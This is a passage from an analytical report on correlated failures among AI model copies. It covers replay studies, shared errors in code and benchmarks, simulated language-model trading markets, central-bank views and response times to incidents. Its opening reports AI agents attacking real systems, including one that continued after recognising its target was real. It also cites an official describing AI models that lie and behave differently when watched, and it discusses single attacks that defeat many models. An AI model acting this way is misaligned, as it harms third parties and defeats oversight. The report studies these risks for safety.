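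The 8% combines several models, so it doesn't reliably show how often copies of one model would do the same thing. Researchers can estimate this better with replays, in which they put a model back into the same situation many times, with no contact between the runs, and count how often it repeats the act. Anthropic used replays to study a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during one of Anthropic's own tests. The company restarted the model from points within the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A warning in the shared instructions might therefore have to be very explicit to stop the copies.

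Anthropic also built a simulation based on this incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

A replay rate is closely related to the failure correlation r. Suppose a dangerous situation arises on a fraction f of occasions and all the copies face it together. Each copy then acts harmfully with probability q, independently of the others, and never does so at other times. One copy acts harmfully with overall probability fq, and two given copies both do so with probability fq². The correlation is

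r = [fq² − (fq)²] / [fq(1 − fq)] = q(1 − f) / (1 − fq)

When f is small, r is almost exactly q. If the situation arises once in a thousand occasions, a replay rate of 80% gives r = 0.80 and a rate of 30% gives r = 0.30. Copies of a model that behaves well 999 times in a thousand can still fail together in the rare case.

The formula assumes that the copies have no contact. If they share a message board, the lower rate helps much less, because one copy acting may be enough to prompt the rest. If each of ten copies has a 30% chance of acting on its own, the chance that at least one does is 97%.

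Both rates come from simulations, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the rates could be different in real situations. But Anthropic's real incidents also include four separate runs of its Opus 4.7 model that attacked the same company without contacting each other. In another incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted that model from points within the same run, it continued the attack most of the time.

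## Experiments on whether language models make the same mistakes

By the early 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate people write the same program and running the versions side by side. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two such programs, which disconnected the system if their results differed too much. With three or more versions, a majority could outvote a faulty one. Both methods depended on different programmers making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a large test of that assumption.

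### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests.

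Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Four versions shared a different fault, a rounding problem in comparing angles, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. People can share a misconception and still write programs that rarely fail together because the rest of their code differs, whereas copies of one program have identical code.

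Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. They trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought the specification had not caused the mistakes their students shared.

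Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. A single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. As they say, this is good evidence that voting is useful, but if the programs had failed independently, groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures. (The 115 expected joint failures would be spread over the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, and a group of three contains three pairs.) The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and two programs failed together on only 429 tests, so nearly all of these groups failed on almost the same tests.

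### How to measure shared error

Suppose two language models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If both are in fact wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors is

(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

In other words, when one model is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time instead of 20%.

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so counting how often they agree doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two models in the example are both right or both wrong on 84% of questions, and chance alone would give 68%. The excess is 16 points out of a possible 32, which is 0.5 again.

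Neither calculation accounts for which wrong answer each model gave, even though one shared wrong answer is harder to notice than several different ones. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA is zero for independent models and one for models that always agree.

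The best measure depends on what the copies do. If each one acts alone and any mistake does harm, an operator needs to know how many will be wrong at once. When copies vote or check each other's work, it matters more whether they give the same wrong answer.

### Asking one model the same question many times

Running one model repeatedly on the same question is the closest experiment to running a fleet of identical copies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) did this with 15 open models and 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The paper measures errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

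The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs, by the formula for the effective number of copies. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median model. If the copies' errors had been scattered evenly around the true answer, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

Part of a model's error on a question repeats every time it answers, and the rest varies from run to run. Averaging removes only the part that varies. If a model typically answers 50 million when the truth is a billion, the average of thirty copies' answers will vary less than a single answer, but it will still be close to 50 million. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the repeated error.

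Discussion did not help much either. When copies read one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the repeated part of the error hardly changed. Accuracy improved only slightly, and a copy that revised its answer alone improved at least as much. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

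These were fairly small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest ones, but the pattern fits other work on repeated runs. Zhang and Martinez had seven models judge each item ten times. They calculate that treating the ten judgments as independent would typically give a standard error about 2.7 times too small.

An experiment on programming found a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems in five programming languages, then simulated majority votes. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures. The choice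 of model affected the benefit much more than the choice of language or prompt, so telling copies of one model to work in different styles would probably help little.

### Whether a different company means different mistakes

Many operators would rather check a model with another company's model than with a copy of itself. This helps, but less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For pairs of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

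| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

The random figure is easy to exceed because question writers include tempting wrong answers, which two students who had never met would also tend to choose. Comparing pairs of models is still informative. On Helm, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising by about 5 points when one model in a pair was a standard deviation more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection between them.

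The researchers also simulated how shared mistakes could affect job applicants. Each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation, around 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuited to the job.

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The cause is unknown. The similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

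In the same study, nine models also judged answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers, and gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A judge is unlikely to catch an error it would make itself. One judge from the Qwen family scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model from another company at 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice test, by 51% to 41%.

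A panel of judges from several companies is a common remedy for this bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel.

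Errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a 2026 forecasting study of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters' errors are usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough.

Using different models is still better than using copies. In the estimation experiment, the correlation was 0.906 between two runs of one model and 0.591 between runs of two different models. Thirty answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers at the higher correlation and 1.65 at the lower one. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

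Company names are a poor guide to which models will make a good mixture. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide in the models' ordinary writing. They collected about 190,000 answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program, which shrinks files by finding repeated patterns. If two models' texts shrink much more together than separately, they have patterns in common. They then repeated the comparison with the characters scrambled, to remove the part of the result that came only from how often each character appeared.

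They compared this measure with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. The excess of shared wrong answers over chance, on a scale with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning did not help predict shared errors, as the averages at the two extremes were 0.141 and 0.139.

The relationship was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 between difference in patterns and shared failure after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen this way makes fewer mistakes. But the measure requires neither an answer key nor access to a model's weights, so an operator could use it to rule out a backup that is too similar to the main model.

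Training each model on separate data would be a more direct way to make their errors independent. Cohen and colleagues show that if each model learns from its own independent sample, the chance that all of them are wrong about a given case shrinks exponentially with the number of models. Three such models that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong together 0.8% of the time. Companies that train on overlapping text do not get this benefit.

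### How much of the agreement is just difficulty

Models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) examined this with 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median agreement between pairs of models, measured with CAPA, was 0.498. After accounting for the estimated difficulty of each question and how well it separated strong models from weak ones, the median remaining correlation between failures was −0.018, which is practically zero.

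The two models that each get 20% of questions wrong show how this can happen. Suppose both answer the same two-thirds of the questions correctly, and each fails on 60% of the remaining third, independently of the other. Each is then wrong on 20% of all questions and both are wrong on 12%, so the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Within the hard third, however, the correlation is zero. A researcher who looked only at the overall figure might wrongly conclude that the models have a hidden link.

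If two models fail together because the questions are hard, replacing one with an equally capable model from another company will do little. Using a more capable model or sending the hard questions to a person might help.

When an operator's whole fleet receives a hard question, most of the copies will fail together, whatever the reason. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same thing with copies of one model. For any given question, the copies' remaining errors were independent, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032, yet thirty copies were worth only 1.1 independent ones.

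Another problem is that Zinner estimates difficulty from the models' own results. If all 395 models had learned the same false fact, a question about it would look extremely hard, and the adjustment would remove the kind of shared error that an operator should worry about. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer. This measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Human disagreement is also a rough measure, but the contrast suggests that many questions are hard for language models in particular.

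Zinner also gave ten models 1,500 new questions. This time a small dependence remained after the adjustment, estimated at 0.068 (range 0.039 to 0.093). The groups of models that tended to fail together hardly matched the companies that made them, though Zinner cautions that this does not make the company irrelevant.

Severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, making joint failure 4.3 times as common (range 3.4 to 5.9). This was a stress test and does not show how often such conflicts occur in real use, but it supports the earlier warning about relying on a correlation from quiet days. The effects of giving the models the same wrong evidence were less certain, and the results for the newer set of models are compatible with no effect. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because the published material lacks the data needed to repeat some of the analyses.

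### When copies need to differ

Agents can cause harm by all choosing the same option, even when no option is wrong in itself. A thousand agents that all pick the same server will overload it, though any other server would have been fine. Trading agents that all sell at once have a similar problem.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple requests, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some players earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and others for giving a different one. People were paired with people, and each of 16 language models was paired with a copy of itself.

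| Reward for | People who gave the same answer | Copies that gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 31% | 72% |
| Differing | 3.5% | 27% |

The models understood the task. Their answers were less alike when they were supposed to differ, and their written reasoning often mentioned the need to choose something obscure. But a copy that reasons the same way is likely to make the same obscure choice. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

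A 27% match rate would cause problems in a large fleet. If two random copies give the same answer 27% of the time, the most common answer must make up at least 27% of all answers. Among 1,000 copies choosing a server, about 270 or more would then choose the same one, even if hundreds were available.

Increasing the randomness of the models' output made their answers match less often, but still more often than human answers did. Asking a model to list many valid answers and then choose one at random also helped. An operator can avoid most of the problem by using an ordinary random-number program to make the choice. For example, the program can set the random delays that keep scheduled agents from starting together, because copies that choose their own delays may choose the same ones.

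### Attacks that work on many models

An attacker who finds an input that defeats one model may be able to reuse it on others. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different attacks are needed to defeat a given share of a group of models. If two attacks can defeat 17 out of 20 models, variety protects the group much less than if each model required a different attack.

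The study focused mainly on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Companies and hobbyists use it because it passes on abilities cheaply. It took fewer distinct attacks to defeat groups of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or from one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models than to defeat the groups of models they were built from. Models with different names and developers can therefore share weaknesses because they had the same teacher.

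Testing each model separately may not reveal weaknesses they share. In a smaller experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 different programs to read handwritten digits, using labels from one teacher model. Attacks on any single program succeeded about as often as before, but substantially fewer distinct attacks were needed to defeat 85% of the group. These counts are estimates, since a better search might find a smaller set of attacks. A single attack can be enough to defeat a whole fleet of identical copies.

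## Simulated markets full of language-model traders

Question-and-answer benchmarks leave out the feedback in a market. As in the flash crash, each trade changes the price that the next trader sees, so a shared mistake can build on itself. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly language models trade and then put them into a simulated market.

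### How alike the models trade

Seven models received the same 64 descriptions of a market. The descriptions differed in the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded to each description five times, and the researchers averaged its five trades.

Two competent traders will both buy an underpriced asset, and this agreement is useful because it moves the price towards the true value. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how much each model typically bought or sold for a given gap between price and true value, and subtracted that amount from its actual trades. Suppose a model usually buys 10 shares when the price is $20 too low, but buys only 4 in a scenario where an analyst is pessimistic, so the unexplained part of its trade is −6. If another model also tends to buy less than usual in the same scenarios,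 the unexplained parts of their trades are correlated.

They were correlated, and more strongly for pairs of more capable models. A pair's average capability and whether its two models shared a provider together explained 48% or 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the general benchmark used to measure capability, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half the variance of the unexplained part, so by the formula for correlated copies they are equivalent to about two independent traders.

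The evidence for the effect of capability is weaker than it looks, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could produce much of the trend. The evidence on providers is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and also found that accuracy mattered more than the company, which makes the finding more believable.

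The unexplained part of a trade is not necessarily a mistake, since it includes sensible reactions to a trend or an analyst's view. Capable models may be more alike partly because they all respond to these signals, while a weak model trades more haphazardly and so does not resemble the others.

### A market with sound information

The simulated market had one asset and ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. The language-model traders saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. In each round they chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much to trade. The other traders bought and sold at random. All the language-model traders in a run used the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

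After each round, the price moved in proportion to the traders' average net purchase. A short calculation shows what this does. Let s be the share of traders that are language models, k the number of shares each buys per dollar of gap, and d the price change when the average trader buys one share. The random orders cancel out on average, so

New gap = (1 − dks) × old gap

With k = 1.5 and an invented d of 0.2, a market of only language models closes 30% of the gap each round. A gap of $20 shrinks to about $0.60 after ten rounds. If only a fifth of the traders are language models, the gap is still about $10.80 after the same ten rounds.

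In the simulations, the average gap between the price and the true value fell steadily for all three models as language models replaced random traders. With no random traders left, the average gap was about $1.33 for Gemini, which bought 1.51 shares per dollar of gap. It was $1.69 for Haiku, which bought 1.25, and $2.10 for Sonnet, which bought 1.15.

This was an easy test, because the models were told roughly what the asset was worth and the random traders ignored that information. Real traders have to work out the value themselves. The result still shows that many identical traders can steady a market when their shared belief is correct.

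### When every trader reads the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues then also gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary to read in every round. In one set of runs, the comments were bland and pointed in different directions, and prices still stayed closer to the true value than in a market of random traders. In the other set, all eight comments said the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The pricing error rose with the share of language models, and when they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

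Suppose the price is still $100 when the true value rises to $120. An agent sees an estimate of about $120 and should buy. But if it believes that estimate is 25 to 30% too high, it values the asset at only $92 to $96, so it sells. The other agents have read the same comments and sell too, which pushes the price further from $120. They have no reason to stop until the price reaches $92 to $96. The error is then $24 to $28, compared with $20 if nobody had traded.

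The formula for the gap still applies, but it now measures the distance to the wrong value. The agents had been useful because they traded firmly on a shared estimate, and that same trading now holds the price near the wrong value. Adding agents only gets it there faster. The random traders do less harm because comments don't influence them.

Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were bland, but when they were false, the share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Some of the agents' selling was probably right by accident, for example just after the true value fell to $90. Sonnet did worst despite being the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, but three models with three runs per condition are too few to conclude much from the ranking.

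The false commentary explains this failure better than the similarity of the models does. It misled all three models, so mixing them would probably not have helped much. Ross and colleagues did not test a mixture. They also did not give different agents different false comments, which would have shown how much of the harm came from all the agents reading the same thing.

The conditions were also harsh, because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and came with trading instructions, and the agents had no independent way to check them. People might have believed the comments too, but the study had no human traders. In a real market, some investors would probably notice that the asset was cheap and buy it. The five- to sevenfold error is therefore good evidence that such a reversal can happen, but a poor guide to how large it would be outside the simulation.

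### A market where selling rules matter more than models

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates AI agents that manage the savings of ordinary clients. The agents invest in 20 large US companies, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Every agent forms a view of each share, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% halve theirs after a client loses 15%. The agents follow formulas rather than using language models, but Kohli bases the similarity of their views on the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured.

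Kohli's main measure of danger is how far the agents' own trading pushes down the whole market in a five-day period so bad that only 1% of such periods are worse. This fall is 0.62% if the agents hold 1% of the market, 1.41% if they hold 5%, and 2.16% if they hold 15%, so it grows more slowly than their share.

Spreading the agents over more model providers made no clear difference to these falls. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions crowd investors into the same companies without moving the whole market much. But the risk rules make agents sell everything at once. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser with the same opinions. That adviser reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates.

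This seems to conflict with Ross and colleagues, whose agents did great damage through a shared opinion, but their market had only one asset, so an agent that disliked it could only move into cash. When Kohli made every agent wrongly pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1.2 to 1.3%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. A mix of providers helped when only one provider's model had the false belief. The market then fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% if it served 10%.

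Kohli also tested remedies, with the agents holding 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on the rare five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No clear change |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Each trade spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' trading once it passes 20% of daily volume | 35% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
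| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Random noise made the agents trade far more often and cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. Combining the three successful changes had no measurable cost, and the cap was needed on only 0.7% of days, compared with about 15% when it was the only remedy.

Varying the settings works much like staggering the expiry dates of certificates. It worked better than slower trading for rules that respond to volatility, because every agent sees the same rise in volatility and identical settings make them all sell together. Slower trading worked better for rules that respond to losses. These rules trigger large sales, and spreading the sales out limits the price drop that would push other clients past their own thresholds.

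Kohli also simulated adding the agents to past crashes. Holding 10% of the market, they would have deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points. The three remedies reduced that to 2.5 points, although the estimate is so uncertain that the remaining effect could be zero. The danger is greatest in a fast crash. In the slower crash of 2008, the agents sold early and had begun buying again before the market reached the bottom, which made the lowest point slightly less deep.

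The comparison between remedies is more reliable than the sizes of the falls. The combined remedy reduced the rare fall by 59 to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. But Kohli chose how many agents have selling rules, and the model has no investors who deliberately buy what the agents are selling. A language model might also override its risk rule or apply it in a way that no formula would predict.

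Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, reach a different conclusion about remedies in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue mathematically that neither a larger fleet nor better monitoring can remove the risk from a shared model, and they want to limit dependence on any single model in advance. Limiting dependence would help against one provider's faulty model in Kohli's simulation, but it would leave the common selling rules in place. Nagaraj and Lee's strongest argument against monitoring concerns irreversible harm and assumes that no review can catch the harmful action in time. That assumption fits a five-day sell order poorly, because someone could still cancel most of it.

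The choice of remedy also affects what a regulator should measure. In 240 simulated markets with varied settings, the concentration of model providers did not help predict later falls. A measure based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation between markets. No single firm knows everyone's combined trading, so firms would have to contribute to a common total. Kohli shows they could do this without revealing individual clients' trades.

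### What the Bank of England is considering

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

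The Bank's fullest public discussion of trading agents came between those two statements, in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June by Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress.

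She also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is studying this but has not proposed a rule. The simulations suggest that a stop would work better in some situations than in others. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause probably helped because it gave new buyers time to arrive. If most traders were misled agents, they would return after a pause with the same false belief, so the pause would have to last until somebody corrected the information. A switch that stopped only AI agents could also do harm if those agents were correcting the price. Kohli's cap is less drastic because it slows the agents without removing them.

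Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop to approve all of agents' actions was "unlikely to be realistic". now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that she compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. She also said that, for regulators, a human must be responsible for the models. A manager can still be responsible for an agent without approving each trade. That responsibility gives the manager a good reason to set limits beforehand, but it will not stop a bad trade already under way.

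The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial firms' use of agents in general, so the share of firms that let agents trade may be smaller.

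St. Clair (2026) interviewed human traders for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. They expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. They have an interest in that forecast, but it agrees with the Bank's view of current use. In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has also raised the problem of traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

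The Bank is running its own simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules and look for the conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. According to the project's poster, they will also test the effects of stress and ways to change the agents' behaviour. Breeden said the work could also examine whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives.

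The project was still under way in late November 2026, and the central banks had not published any results. It could show whether language models that manage whole portfolios would move money between shares in a crisis or sell them all. Neither of the two existing simulations can show this, because Ross and colleagues gave real language models only one asset to trade, and Kohli's 20-asset simulation had no language models.

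## How much time was left to intervene, and what gained more

The Ariane 5 failure took about two seconds, so nobody could have intervened. In the other cases people had minutes, hours or days. Times in the table are measured from the start of each failure, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Trigger | First alarm | Cause found | Spread stopped | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
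| AT&T, 1990 | Closely spaced call messages | Within minutes | 2 to 3 hours | About 7½ hours | 9 hours |
| Flash crash, 2010 | A sale of 75,000 contracts | — | Almost 5 months | 13 minutes, by an automatic pause | 36 minutes |
| Knight, 2012 | Orders with a reused flag | 89 minutes before the start | — | 45 minutes | Losses were permanent |
| Azure, 2012 | 29 February | 75 minutes | 2 h 38 min | 2 h 55 min | 13 hours for most clusters, 34 for all |
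| O2, 2018 | An expired certificate | Under 20 minutes | About 12 hours | Every machine failed at once | 23 hours |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty pattern file | — | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes | Days |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | An update | 2 to 3 days | A week, tentatively | About 3 days | About 4 days |
| San Francisco, 2025 | A blackout | 5 hours | — | 6 hours | The next day |
| Wuhan, 2026 | Unknown | Within minutes | Not disclosed | — | 4 months, in three districts |
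| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Impossible tasks | 10½ days | 11 to 12 days | 5 days at Hugging Face, nearly 11 at OpenAI | — |

In these incidents, people usually took between 45 minutes and several hours to stop the problem once they could see that something was wrong. Typical response times are probably shorter, because an outage that an engineer ends in three minutes rarely becomes well known.

The slowest step varied from case to case. Detection took longest when the failure was silent, as with GPT-4o and OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's alarm came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, when all the harm to Hugging Face had already been done. Knight received a warning before any harm, but nobody read it, and its technicians then spent the 45 minutes on diagnosis. Waymo lost time deciding whether to suspend its service. At Azure and CrowdStrike, people knew fairly soon what was wrong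 and spent most of the time on repairs.

Operators could often have intervened before diagnosing the problem, as Knight could have by disconnecting its system. If Azure's staff had switched off customer management when the alarm sounded, instead of after finding the cause, they would have gained 100 minutes. But they would have frozen customers' applications worldwide over an alarm nobody yet understood, which most managers would hesitate to do.

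### Five seconds or 75 minutes

Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 copies of a model, and 1% of them meet a trigger at the same moment. Each of these 10,000 copies then takes one harmful, irreversible action, such as a payment, every ten seconds. Together they take 1,000 such actions a second.

The copies would take 4.5 million harmful actions if people stopped them after 75 minutes, the time Azure's first alarm alone took. If people stopped them at OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert, the total would be 1.8 million. An automatic brake that acts after five seconds would limit it to 5,000.

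The brake can do this only if it can detect the failure within five seconds. If each healthy copy takes one irreversible action an hour, the 990,000 healthy copies together take about 275 a second. The failure raises the total to about 1,275, which a simple counter would detect at once. But if healthy copies also act every ten seconds, the total is 100,000 a second with or without the failure. The brake would then have to check whether each action was good, which is much harder than counting.

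A fast brake also has many chances to give a false alarm. One that checks the fleet every five seconds makes 17,280 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the brake stops a healthy fleet once or twice a day. The operator could require two bad readings in a row, but this would allow another 5,000 harmful actions in a real failure. If false readings were independent, a false stop would then happen about once in 16 years. False readings probably aren't independent, because a burst of legitimate work usually lasts longer than five seconds and would produce two high readings in a row.

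### The record of market brakes

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with automatic halts. The United States introduced a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987. It now stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops it again at 13%, and ends trading for the day at 20%. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, it tripped once between 1988 and the start of 2020, and then four times in ten days as the pandemic began.

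After the flash crash, regulators added circuit breakers for individual securities. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a trial version began in June 2010, and its successor, limit up-limit down, was approved in May 2012. The newer rule keeps each security's price within a moving band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge.

The new rule faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a global sell-off. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 halts that day. Most were in exchange-traded products, which are funds whose shares trade like a company's. According to a staff summary given at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016), more than half of the halts were repeats in the same securities, and more than half came while prices were recovering.

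The way trading restarted was part of the problem. After each pause, an auction set a new price, but NYSE Arca, the main exchange for these funds, limited how far that price could move. Many orders could not be filled within the limit, so they went straight into ordinary trading, pushed the price out of its band again and caused the next pause. Of 462 funds in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), 90 had at least one pause, 50 had more than four, and one had 11.

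Three of the funds tracked the S&P 500. Two followed the index futures fairly closely that morning, and the gap between their buying and selling prices grew to about six times its usual size. Trading in the third was paused twice, and between the pauses its gap was more than 250 times the usual size. The pauses may have been a symptom of the trouble as well as a cause, but they clearly did not restore order in that fund.

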